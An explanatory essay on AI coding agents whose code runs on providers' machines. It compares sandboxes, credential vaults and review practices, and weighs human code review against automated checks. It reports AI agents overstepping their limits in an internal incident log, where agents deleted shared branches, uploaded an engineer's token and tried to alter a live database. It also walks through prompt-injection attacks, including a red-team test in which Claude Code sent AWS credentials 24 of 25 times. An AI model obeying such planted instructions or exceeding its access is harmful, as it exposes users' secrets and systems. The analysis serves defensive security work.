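# AI-written code run by its provider, and what happens to independent human review

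## Where AI-written code runs and who can read it

Several AI companies sell products that write software and then run it on the companies' own computers. A customer describes in ordinary language what the software should do, and gets back a proposed change to an existing program, a chart, or a working website. The provider is the company that supplies the AI model or app builder and runs the code it writes. Some providers give customers all the code in a form they can run anywhere, but others give them code that works only while the provider's servers are running.

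Whether anyone outside the provider can check AI-written code depends on whose machines run it and whether an independent person reads it. These two factors are easy to confuse, but in practice where the code runs doesn't determine whether an independent person reads it.

### Basic terms

Source code is the text that tells a computer what to do, and running the code means having a computer carry out those instructions. For example, a billing program might contain a line that adds a 2% charge to every invoice more than 30 days overdue. A person who reads the source can see this rule directly. Someone who only sees the invoices the program produces could work out the late charge from enough of them, but might never notice another rule that applies to one customer on one day of the year.

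Programming teams usually keep their source code in a repository, a store that holds every past version, often on a service such as GitHub. To change 30 days to 20, a programmer edits a separate copy, or branch, and opens a pull request, which proposes the change to the shared code so that others can inspect it first. The pull request shows a diff, the lines added and removed. In code review, a colleague reads the diff, asks questions, and accepts the change or sends it back. Merging adds the change to the shared code. Users may notice nothing until somebody publishes the new version to the machines that serve them.

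A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. The model only produces text. A program called the harness passes it instructions, runs the commands it outputs, and keeps a history of the instructions, actions and results, called the session record. This record can show things that the finished code cannot, such as who asked for 20 days or whether the agent opened a file of customer data.

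Because an agent runs commands that nobody has read beforehand, providers usually confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials running code can reach. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes the risk that someone hides instructions in a file or website to trick the model into sending a user's data to a stranger. An egress control, a rule on where code in the sandbox may send data, limits or blocks such transfers. Business customers of Anthropic's chatbot can turn off the sandbox's network access, but any connections they have set up to outside tools stay open.

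### Four arrangements

OpenAI's Codex cloud runs on the company's machines and returns its work as code. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the service copies the customer's repository into a container (a common kind of sandbox), runs any set-up scripts, and configures the agent's internet access, which is off by default. The agent then issues commands in a loop to write code, run tests and try to check its own work. When it finishes, the customer sees an answer and a diff, and can open a pull request or make a further request. The programmer and blogger Willison, in *OpenAI Codex*, reported at the launch in May 2025 that a task took about eight to ten minutes, and praised OpenAI for publishing the file that specifies the environment. A customer can therefore inspect and test a reference copy of the environment, but not the machine that did the job. *Introducing Codex*, OpenAI's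 launch announcement, pointed users to terminal logs and test results as evidence of what the agent had done, but still called it essential that they review all of its code by hand.

Claude Code on the web works in much the same way. Anthropic says that, by default, a session runs on an isolated virtual machine that the company manages. The agent pushes its changes to a branch of the customer's repository, and the customer reads the diff, comments on individual lines and creates the pull request. An organization can also route these sessions to its own machines.

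A chatbot may write code just to answer a question. When a user asks for the trend in a spreadsheet, ChatGPT may write a short Python program, run it and show a chart. The user wanted the chart, and nobody merges the program into a codebase. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* advises users to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before they rely on the result. This is sound advice, but a user who cannot read Python cannot review the code.

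Software developers who build on Claude see somewhat more. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, each response normally includes the commands that Claude ran and what they printed. But files that Claude leaves outside a designated output folder stay in the container, which expires 30 days after it is created. OpenAI's containers expire after 20 minutes of inactivity, according to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*. Anthropic's current web search tool also starts code execution without the developer asking for it, to filter the results before they reach the model.

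With Lovable, Replit and Base44, the provider's AI writes a whole application and the provider hosts it for the application's users. The application's owner may never have programmed. Lovable supplies the web hosting, sign-in system, database and file storage. Owners can view the code in Lovable's editor and have Lovable sync it with a repository they control. The repository doesn't include the database records or the owner's stored passwords and keys, and Lovable holds the credentials for its built-in AI features, which can't be exported. Lovable lists nine steps for moving the database and the rest of the server side elsewhere, after which the owner is responsible for backups, monitoring and security.

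Replit's *Projects and files* describes a similar situation. Owners can download a project or sync it to GitHub, but they must set up the keys, database and publishing configuration again in the new copy. The customer's own organization can also block the export of source code, because Replit lets a workspace administrator ban it.

Base44 is the clearest case of lock-in, the cost and loss a customer faces when moving to another provider. Customers on its free plan can view their code, and those on higher plans can download it, but Base44 says the download "still relies on Base44 to run". The database, login system and integrations work only on Base44's servers, so a customer who leaves must replace them and rewrite the code that uses them. Replit can import a Base44 project's design and much of its program logic, but not its server side, logins or data.

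A coding agent can also run on the customer's own machines, as Claude Code does when a programmer starts it from a laptop. Anthropic still hosts the model, so all prompts and model outputs cross the network, as Anthropic's *Data policies* explains. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days under its standard business terms. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript on the laptop for 30 days, unless the user changes the period. OpenAI's Codex CLI is the same type of product, and AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry describes it as an agent that can read, change and run code in a folder the user chooses.

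| Arrangement | Can the customer read the code? | See it run? | Keep the session record? | Take the software away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's machines, code returned as a pull request (Codex cloud, Claude Code on the web) | Yes, in the customer's own repository | Partly, through logs and test results | Partly; the provider stores it, and export depends on the product and plan | Yes |
| Code run to answer a question (ChatGPT, Claude) | Usually, if the user looks or asks | Partly, through the printed output | Developers can save each response; the container expires | The files it produced, yes; the environment, no |
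| Provider writes and hosts the application (Lovable, Replit, Base44) | Yes, in the editor | The application, yes; the servers behind it, only through the provider's tools | Partly; a connected repository keeps the changes to the code, not the whole history of the agent's work | Lovable and Replit: yes, after rebuilding some parts. Base44: the code, but not the system it needs |
| Customer's own machines (Claude Code or Codex CLI on a laptop) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the customer saves it before it expires | It is already there |

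The column on session records leaves out the most variation. OpenAI offers an interface for exporting Codex activity and audit data, but only to Enterprise customers. A Claude user can pull a cloud session into a terminal, but the earlier part of a long session arrives as a summary. The original messages remain readable on Anthropic's site until somebody deletes the session, and deletion is permanent.

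A service can also fit more than one row. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service for developers in which Anthropic runs the harness and the customer chooses whether the sandbox runs in Anthropic's cloud or on the customer's infrastructure. Another option puts the whole service on the customer's side. In the standard version, Anthropic stores the event history and the customer can fetch all of it, even though the agent works on Anthropic's machines. Different parties can therefore run the sandbox and the harness, and who runs the harness largely determines who holds the record.

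### What counts as independent human review

Independent human review means that a person who did not produce a change reads the code itself, by means the provider does not control, and can block the change. Ordinary use of a coding agent can leave any of these four conditions unmet.

When an agent writes code, someone other than the customer who asked for it must review it. The customer may not have typed a line, but whoever gave the instruction brings the same misunderstandings to the result. If they wrongly believe that the contract allows a late charge after 20 days, they will read a line that adds the charge on that schedule and find it correct. Companies with strict controls call this rule separation of duties, meaning that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. OpenAI's advice that users check the agent's code by hand is worth following, but it does not satisfy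 this rule if the user checks alone.

Records can make it hard to tell afterwards whether two people were involved in a change. By default, Base44 is listed as the author of the changes it sends to a repository (Base44, *Using GitHub*). Lovable's changes on GitHub carry the name of the member who prompted them if that member has connected a GitHub account. On GitLab and Bitbucket, they carry no such name unless an administrator on a higher-priced plan turns the feature on. When Claude Code's auto-fix feature is on, the agent can answer a reviewer's comments from the user's own GitHub account, so what looks like a discussion between two colleagues may involve only one person, although a label marks the agent's replies.

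The reader must also see the code directly. Anthropic's chatbot gives users readable summaries of its actions, which help them decide when to stop the agent. But the system under review writes those summaries, and a model that has misread the task will probably describe its work in the same mistaken terms. Trying out the finished application doesn't replace reading the code either, as the billing example shows.

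One reason to review code with tools the provider does not control is that the provider's own view may be incomplete. Claude Code on the web has a diff view on Anthropic's site. Before the agent pushes its work, the view shows the agent's own edits but omits changes made by commands it ran, such as an automatic formatter. After a push, it omits anything the agent has changed since. Anthropic documents these omissions, and they appear to be a harmless limit of the product. Still, a reviewer who used only that page could approve less than the whole change without knowing it. Downloading the branch gives the reviewer everything in it.

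Last, the reader needs the power to reject code before it runs. On Base44, a reader who controlled only the publish button could not always do this. A live application stays on its last published version until someone publishes again, but when the owner saves and redeploys a backend function, a piece of the program that runs on Base44's servers, the application's automations use the new version immediately.

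### Hosting and review are separate

Nothing in the definition mentions whose machines run the code. All four combinations exist:

| | An independent person reads the code | No independent person reads it |
|---|---|---|
| **The provider's machines run it** | A Lovable application whose owner requires a colleague to approve each pull request | A Lovable application that its owner builds and publishes without opening the code |
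| **The customer's machines run it** | A change that Claude Code makes on a laptop and a colleague reads before the merge | A program that an agent writes on a laptop and its owner runs because it seems to work |

The top left cell takes some setup to reach. A team connects its Lovable project to a repository, sets the main branch to accept changes only through review, and gives Lovable a separate branch to work on. If Lovable tries to write to the protected branch, the repository service rejects the attempt and the work goes to a side branch, where it stays until someone merges it. The application runs on Lovable's servers throughout. Base44 also supports branches and pull requests for customers who pay for the GitHub connection.

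The bottom right cell is popularly known as vibe coding, a term from the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy for building software entirely by prompting an AI. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, a legal and security critique, takes the term to imply accepting the code without thorough review or manual testing. A vibe coder running a local agent on a laptop has every file and the full transcript, but may read neither. Moving code off the provider's machines lets the customer review it but doesn't ensure that they will.

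The two variables influence each other. Codex cloud ends each coding task by showing the customer a diff, while a Lovable owner can go from an idea to a public website without seeing one. Hosting matters even more for outsiders. Kemper points out that customers and regulators have a harder time finding flaws in closed-source software because researchers must first reconstruct the source. Flaws in a hosted application can be even harder to find, since the part that runs on the provider's servers never reaches outsiders in any form.

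### Four positions and five questions

Supporters of provider sandboxes argue that confining an agent to the provider's machines limits the damage from its errors and from attacks on it better than asking people to approve each step. Others would have machines check the code, because human readers can't keep pace with AI-written code but tests, automated reviewers and formal proofs can. Critics of both approaches want code that outsiders can read and move to other machines, since customers who can do neither have to trust what the provider says the code does. A compromise is to accept provider hosting if outsiders can verify it, for instance through attestation, in which hardware or a build system signs a statement about which software is running or how it was built.

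Five questions divide them, and evidence bears on each:

1. Do people still review AI-written code, and what do they find? If reviewers catch little, giving them up costs little.
2. Does an approval record show that a person decided, or only that somebody clicked?
3. How well does provider isolation hold, both against attackers and against the agents inside it? The argument for sandboxes leans on this more than on anything else.
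4. Who checks an application that the same provider both writes and hosts, when its owner cannot read code?
5. What can customers, auditors and regulators see at present, and how much of that depends on the provider's choosing to show it?

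## The case for running the code inside the provider's sandbox

The first argument for provider sandboxes is that they can protect data without relying on a person to check every command. An agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and someone who has to approve them all will probably stop reading them. If the sandbox holds no customer records, the agent can't leak them from it, however many commands it runs.

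Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) sets out the argument. The risk from an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as people give agents more access, so Anthropic tries to cap it. A cap works whether the trouble starts with a careless user, a model that takes a harmful step nobody asked for, or an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection). For example, if the sandbox contains no password, none of them can steal one from it.

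Some of these failures have already happened inside Anthropic. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log: agents deleted branches from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness.

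Supporters still want some actions to require approval. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff use Codex, says that everyday actions should go ahead without interruption inside a bounded environment, while riskier ones should stop for review. Another AI model sometimes does the reviewing.

### What the 93% and 84% figures measure

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The company calls this approval fatigue and says it appeared within weeks.

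The 93% approval rate doesn't measure how often users made the wrong decision. Suppose that users saw 1,000 prompts and approved 930, and that ten of the commands would have done real damage. The 70 refusals could have stopped all ten or none of them, and the approval rate would be 93% either way. Most of what an agent asks to do is routine, such as running the tests or creating a folder, so even a very careful user would approve nearly everything.

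To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many of the dangerous requests people approved. It would also help to know how long they spent on each prompt and whether they refused less as a session went on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most prompts, provides some of this evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

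This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Perhaps they already had the habit of clicking yes. Or perhaps they cared less because they were in a test environment, and might have read more closely if their own projects had been at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces the prompts, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the experiment.

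Data from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. By August users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. Users can evidently refuse an agent's request when they have an opinion about it. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, because a plan is probably more likely than a single command to need changing.

 

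A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off, so those sessions had no approvals to study. But skipping prompts isn't always careless. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, yet interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch the whole job and step in when it goes wrong, which may be a sensible way to supervise as long as they can follow what the agent is doing.

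Approving a permission prompt is also different from reviewing code, because the user decides whether an agent may run a command now, while a reviewer reads the finished change. People might click through prompts and still read pull requests carefully, so the 93% figure doesn't show whether independent review works.

The other well-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which reports that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal usage. A programmer who used to face 100 prompts a day would now face 16, mostly when the agent wanted something outside the sandbox. Those 16 are probably more worth reading. But the figure measures interruptions, not accidents, and the sandbox ran on the programmers' own computers, so it supports sandboxing in general but doesn't show that the sandbox should be on the provider's machines.

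### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for developers, keeps the session record, the harness and the sandbox apart. The three once shared a container, and when it failed, the session was lost. Engineers could find the cause only by opening the container, which often held a customer's data, so in effect they couldn't debug it. Now the harness can replace a failed sandbox, and if the harness fails, a new one can read the record and continue from the last event.

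The company first specifies which packages (ready-made pieces of software) the program needs and which addresses the sandbox may contact. Under the limited network setting in Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, if the list of addresses is empty, the sandbox can't reach any outside addresses, but it can still use the repositories attached to the session. Each session gets a fresh container. Anthropic's system uses the company's GitHub token to copy in the repository, and connects git, the program that tracks versions of the code, so that the agent can fetch and push without handling the token. It also installs the packages before the agent uses the sandbox.

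While the agent works, the harness writes each event to the session record, which is outside the sandbox. An event might be a command that opens the file containing the 30-day rule. The security company Pluto Security (2026) examined the service from inside a sandbox that April and concluded that code there could not tamper with the record.

Suppose the agent also needs to look up invoices in the company's online accounting service, which requires a key. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a system that keeps the real key in a vault, a store outside the sandbox, and gives the sandbox a meaningless placeholder. Anthropic's system replaces the placeholder with the key as a request leaves. The company can restrict the replacement to requests sent to particular addresses. It can also restrict the replacement to the request's header, where most services look for a key, because the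 agent often fills the body with material it is working on.

Finally, the agent pushes its change to a branch, and Claude Code on the web adds another check. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) holds the GitHub credentials and accepts pushes only to the session's working branch.

Codex cloud has a simpler way to protect secrets. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases. During set-up, scripts can use the network and the customer's secrets, for example to download a private package. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent offline by default, which Willison called sensible. The agent can't leak a removed password or use it to look up an invoice, so this arrangement suits jobs that need only the code and its packages. The protection also depends on the customer's set-up script, because a script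 that wrote the password to a file would presumably leave it there for the agent to find.

The provider doesn't always destroy the container as soon as the job is done. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that Managed Agents saves the container when a session goes idle, so that work can resume. OpenAI keeps a copy of a Codex container as it stood after set-up, including the repository, for up to 12 hours. On business plans, colleagues with access to the same environment share that copy. Anthropic keeps a similar snapshot for Claude Code on the web for about seven days. These copies save time on the next task.

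### What each barrier prevents

Some of these barriers hold whatever the model tries to do, while others depend on a model or a person making the right choice. Anthropic tells its customers that "Model behavior is not a security control." The middle column below assumes that each barrier works as designed, though barriers have sometimes failed to.

| Barrier | Harm it prevents whatever the model intends | Harm it only makes less likely |
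|---|---|---|
| A separate machine or container for each session | Commands that read or delete files on the customer's laptop | Damage to outside systems that the customer connects to the session |
| No internet access | Direct connections to an attacker's server | Leaks through channels that stay open, such as the connection to the provider |
| A list of allowed addresses | Connections to addresses that aren't on the list | Leaks through a service that is on the list |
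| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Copying those credentials from the sandbox | Misuse of the services they open |
| Pushes limited to one branch | A push that overwrites the main branch | Bad code in the main branch, since somebody may merge it |
| Permission prompts | None | Actions that an attentive user would refuse |
| Model training and automated checks on actions | None | Harmful actions of most kinds |

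A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access to be effective. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out any keys it can read, while one that can change any file could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The barriers in the last row can be very good without being complete. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection test, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. Attackers can usually try more than once, though, and the success rate rose to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

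A training exercise in February 2026 shows why a hard limit can matter more than the model's judgment. An Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The request came from the real user, so little about it looked suspicious. A sandbox that couldn't see the credentials, or couldn't reach the address, would have stopped the theft.

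### A stolen token

Suppose that in the billing task, the documentation for one of the packages contains a hidden instruction to collect any keys the agent can find and send them to a certain address, and that the model follows the instruction.

In Anthropic's earlier design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. The agent could read the accounting key and send it to an attacker, who could use it from another computer long after the session ended, until somebody noticed and cancelled it. Anthropic also describes a worse possibility, in which an attacker uses stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions and gives them work to do. Tokens with narrower permissions would help, but choosing those permissions means guessing what a model can't do with them, and Anthropic expects such guesses to go out of date as models improve.

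If the key is in a vault, the same agent obeys the same instruction but finds only the placeholder. The attacker then receives a useless string, if the sandbox can reach the attacker's address at all. This protection depends on the company listing the accounting service as the only place where the system may fill in the real key. Anthropic strongly recommends such a list but also offers an unrestricted setting, under which the system would presumably fill in the real key in a request to the attacker too.

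The attacker can still do some harm without learning the key. While the session lasts, the agent can send requests to the accounting service, and the system will add the key to them, so a hidden instruction to cancel every unpaid invoice might succeed. Pluto Security found that vault secrets stayed out of the sandbox, and described the remaining danger as misuse of permissions the agent already had. A key that can only read invoices would prevent the cancellations, but the agent might still copy the invoices somewhere the attacker can see.

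The vault has a gap too. Some services accept a long-lived key and return a temporary one for later requests. The system hides keys only in outgoing requests, so the temporary key arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make that exchange themselves and put the resulting key in the vault.

### Updates, shared machines and users who can't read commands

A provider that runs the harness and the sandbox can update them for all its customers at once, for ordinary upkeep as well as security. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to rush its work as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at a time. Anthropic added a workaround to the harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem and no longer needed it. Customers with their own harness would have had to discover both facts themselves. Those who run cloud sessions on their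 own machines also have to install new versions, and Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* mentions a feature that fails on machines that haven't been upgraded.

However, the provider can also change things the customer was happy with. Anthropic notes that other companies' hosted tools can start behaving differently after a customer has approved them, while a customer can inspect a local tool and pin its version. The same reasoning applies to a provider's sandbox. Automatic updates on laptops also reduce the advantage of hosting, except for people who have turned them off.

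The argument about keeping customers separate is more complicated, because hosting creates much of the problem it solves. A provider's servers run code for many strangers, which a programmer's laptop normally doesn't, so the provider has to protect customers from each other and itself from all of them. For code that Claude runs in its chatbot, Anthropic uses gVisor, an established program that sits between a container and the core of the operating system. The company says it trusts established tools like this more than the newer parts it built around them, because well-resourced attackers have been testing the established tools for years.

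The provider's sandbox helps developers who serve many users keep each user's data separate. Suppose an accounting firm offers its clients an agent that analyzes their books. If the firm ran all the agents on one server, a mistake could expose one client's accounts to another. Managed Agents gives each session its own container, and the firm can keep a separate vault of credentials for each client. The firm could build this itself, but a small firm may not have the security engineers it would need.

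The last practical argument is that some users can't judge what they are approving. Anthropic gives the example of a command that deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. A programmer can read the command and decide whether to approve it, but an office worker who sees only a row of symbols has no good basis for deciding. Anthropic concludes that such users need a boundary that is always on and doesn't rely on them.

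This seems right, but it is an argument for isolating the code securely, not necessarily for running it on the provider's servers. Anthropic's example comes from Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. The user chooses a folder, and the code can't access the rest of the computer. Running the code on the provider's servers protects the same user with even less effort, as when somebody asks a chatbot to analyze a spreadsheet.

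### What hosting adds to a local sandbox

Much of the protection described so far is available on a laptop. OpenAI says that Codex, when run on a programmer's own machine, has no network access by default and can write only to the project it is working on. Docker, which makes widely used container software, offers a local sandbox in which a proxy on the user's computer adds the real credentials and the agent gets only a stand-in. Companies can also impose local limits centrally, as OpenAI does for its own staff with rules that individual users can't override. A company with good engineers can therefore have strict limits, hidden keys and central control without moving the agent's work to a provider's cloud.

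One advantage of hosting is that the sandbox starts without any of the user's files except those they upload. A local sandbox has to hide the rest of the laptop from the agent. Claude Code's local sandbox lets the agent read files outside the project and relies mainly on blocking the network to stop their contents from leaving the laptop. If the user approves a new address, the agent may be able to send the contents there.

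A local sandbox is also easier for users to bypass. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user can click to approve a command that then runs outside. In a hosted session, a careless user can expose the network or a connected service, but can't give the agent's commands direct access to their laptop. Given how many people approve dangerous commands or turn the prompts off, this is probably the best safety argument for hosting in particular.

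Convenience also matters because people tend to abandon protections that get in their way. Anthropic describes local sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A hosted session comes with the sandbox already built and keeps running after the user closes the laptop.

These advantages shrink as customers connect more things to the sandbox. Pluto Security found that the quick-start settings for Managed Agents in April 2026 allowed unrestricted internet access and let agents run every built-in tool without approval. *Secrets & Network*, a guide from the maker of the AI code editor Cursor, explains how to connect hosted agents to a business's private network. An agent with that connection may reach many of the same systems as an employee's laptop. Security software on a customer's own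 machines also can't monitor work done in the provider's sandbox, which is one reason some customers prefer to run the sandbox themselves.

The case for hosting is much stronger for a small business that would never set up a sandbox than for a bank that already maintains a good one. In both cases, the sandbox limits what the agent can do while it works, but does not prevent errors in the billing rules it writes. If the contract allows a late charge only after 30 days and the agent writes 20, it can still push that mistake to a branch it has permission to use. Once somebody merges and deploys the code, it runs in the company's billing system with real credentials, and the sandbox no longer limits what it can reach.

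## The case for letting machines check the code

A sandbox won't catch the error if the billing program adds its late charge after 20 days instead of 30. Catching such errors has traditionally been the job of a colleague who reads the pull request. Some programmers now want tests, AI reviewers, monitoring and formal proofs to do most of this checking, because agents write code much faster than anyone can read it.

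Advocates of machine checking disagree about how much to leave to people. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, no longer advises reviewing every generated line, but still wants some review of every change and a person who owns the decision to ship it. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, made it a rule, after years of reviewing by hand, not to read any of the code his agents write. He doesn't think this is safe, but accepts the risk so that he can work at an agent's speed. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, a position paper with no new data, argues that agents should replace human reviewers for the vast majority of changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

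### Why reading doesn't keep up

Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. With the same increase, a team that used to spend an hour a day reading changes would need a full working day to read them at the same pace.

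Other companies' data suggest the same problem. Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers, found that the median review took more than five times as long once teams used AI heavily. GitClear found that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users, but are only about 12% more productive than they were a year earlier. GitClear's two figures have different baselines, so they don't show exactly how much of the extra code is worth having. Osmani warns that Faros sells into this market, though he has an interest too, since he helps build a coding tool.

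Monperrus reports that developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their hours on code review, and that authors often wait more than a day for a response. He argues that review achieves little when an agent wrote the code, because a person facing hundreds of plausible lines will approve them if they look right and the tests pass. If he is right, waiting for review slows development without making the software much safer.

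Both writers rely on a 2013 study at Microsoft, in which only 14% of the 570 review comments classified were about defects. Monperrus concludes that human review catches too little to be worthwhile. Osmani thinks the finding also weakens the case for machine reviewers, because the other comments taught people how the software worked and kept the team's habits consistent. A team that stops reading code needs another way to do both, and Monperrus suggests pair programming, mentoring and explanations written by agents. The 14% figure also doesn't measure how much the defect comments were worth. One comment that prevents a wrong charge to every customer could justify the time spent on many comments about variable names.

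Osmani says that how soon a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo a failure that the checks miss. A misplaced button on a website takes a minute to fix, but if the billing program overcharges thousands of customers, the company has to find them, refund them and explain itself.

### What each kind of check can establish

A test runs the program on a chosen case and compares the result with the expected one. One test might create an invoice that is 31 days overdue and check for a late charge. The faulty program passes this test because it also charges at 31 days. A test at 25 days would expose the mistake, but somebody has to think of it, and an agent working from the 20-day rule will probably write tests that agree with that rule.

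An AI reviewer reads the change and gives a judgement. Monperrus notes that it can consider the whole file, the tests and the code's history at once, while a person usually looks at the diff. It may find a problem that nobody thought to test for, but it can be wrong or reach a different verdict the next time. Monperrus calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, which is hard to reconcile with Osmani's observation that models don't reliably give the same answer twice.

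Monitoring happens after the program is released, so it can catch a fault only once the fault has started to affect somebody. A formal proof shows that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do, in every case the specification covers.

| Check | What it can establish | Would it catch a charge after 20 days? | Would it catch a rule for one customer on one day of the year? |
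|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The program gives the expected result in the chosen cases | Yes, if a test uses an invoice 21 to 30 days overdue | Only if somebody tests that customer on that day |
| AI reviewer | A model judges that the code looks right | Probably, if it knows what the contract says | Quite possibly, but with no guarantee |
| Monitoring | The live program behaves as expected so far | Perhaps, after some customers have paid | Perhaps, if somebody investigates that invoice |
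| Formal proof | The program meets the specification in every case covered | Yes, if the specification says 30 | Yes, if the specification allows no exceptions |

Martin combines several of these methods. For a service that reports football scores, he writes down what users need, such as scores that match the real games and answers within 200 milliseconds. An agent turns these requirements into tests, which he doesn't read either. Different AI models then review the code. One sees only the diff, another the whole repository, and a third only the specification. Finally, he uses the program himself and tries to break it.

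This keeps a person in charge of what the program is for, though it isn't independent human review, since nobody reads the code. Martin would catch the 20-day mistake if he tried an invoice that was 25 days overdue. He would be much less likely to find the rule that applies to one customer once a year. He says that when everything passes, he knows of nothing to fix, but there may still be something he doesn't know about.

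Mistakes like the 20-day charge are logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules about how it should behave. They are hard for older automated tools to find, because those tools mostly look for crashes and similar failures, and the billing program runs normally while it charges people too early. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Finding these bugs is one of the better reasons to want an AI reviewer, even on a team with good tests.

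### How well AI reviewers perform

Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on nearly every pull request. According to Osmani, its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, and the share of pull requests that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The reviewer doesn't approve anything, and a person still decides what to merge.

The 1% figure measures false alarms rather than missed bugs. A reviewer that found one obvious bug and missed a hundred others would have a perfect score. The figure may also understate false alarms, because engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it as incorrect.

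A second, more informative figure comes from the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic looked back at them and found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third before release and missed the rest. These bugs had all got past Anthropic's other checks, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain. But the analysis can't show how the AI reviewer would do without people, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught and the AI might have missed.

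Outside evidence is less favorable to automated review. Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests from GitHub projects with AI-generated code in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The others had both kinds of reviewer or had received a formal verdict, such as an approval.

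A merge rate doesn't measure how many defects a reviewer catches. If a reviewer approved every change, projects might merge them all, including the faulty ones. A better reviewer who found a fatal flaw in a third of the changes would lower the merge rate and improve the software. The gap of 23 percentage points could therefore exist because AI reviewers were useless, because they were strict, or for some other reason.

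The two groups probably also differed before anyone reviewed them. Open-source maintainers choose what to look at. If nobody wants a proposed feature, perhaps only the automated reviewers will comment on it, and the project will close it without merging it. The low merge rate would then reflect the lack of human interest, not the quality of the automated comments. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but a significance test can't rule out this explanation.

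The study also tried to measure how useful the automated comments were. The researchers counted a comment as useful if it contained keywords about critical problems, such as crashes and security flaws, or about important ones, such as poor performance and code that is hard to maintain. They checked the matches by hand, then calculated the share of useful comments in each of the 98 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on and that projects closed without merging. In 59 of these (60.2%), at most about 30% of the comments were useful. Twelve of the 13 reviewing tools averaged below 60% useful comments.

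Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues conclude that poor comments contribute substantially to abandonment. Their data can't establish this, because they didn't apply the measure to the AI-reviewed changes that projects merged, which might have had equally poor comments. Nor did they apply it to human comments, which might not score well, given the Microsoft result. A comment such as "the contract allows 30 days" could also contain none of the measure's keywords and still be the most valuable one on the page.

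The tools in the study also vary in kind. GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general AI reviewer, accounts for 36 of the 98 closed pull requests. The data seem to come from the months after Codex's launch in May 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

The study cites an earlier analysis in which programmers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of automated ones, depending on the tool. Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, hardly ever find their AI reviewer wrong. Better models may explain much of the difference, but a comment can also be correct and not worth acting on. To find out which reviewers catch more, somebody would need to plant known faults in a set of changes, randomly assign people and AI reviewers to them, and count what each group found.

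### What a proof covers

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) prefers having an AI prove its code correct to having people review it. Somebody first writes the specification and a mathematical description of how the program and the computer behave. The AI then writes a proof that the specification follows from the description, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. If the AI makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the AI or read its proof.

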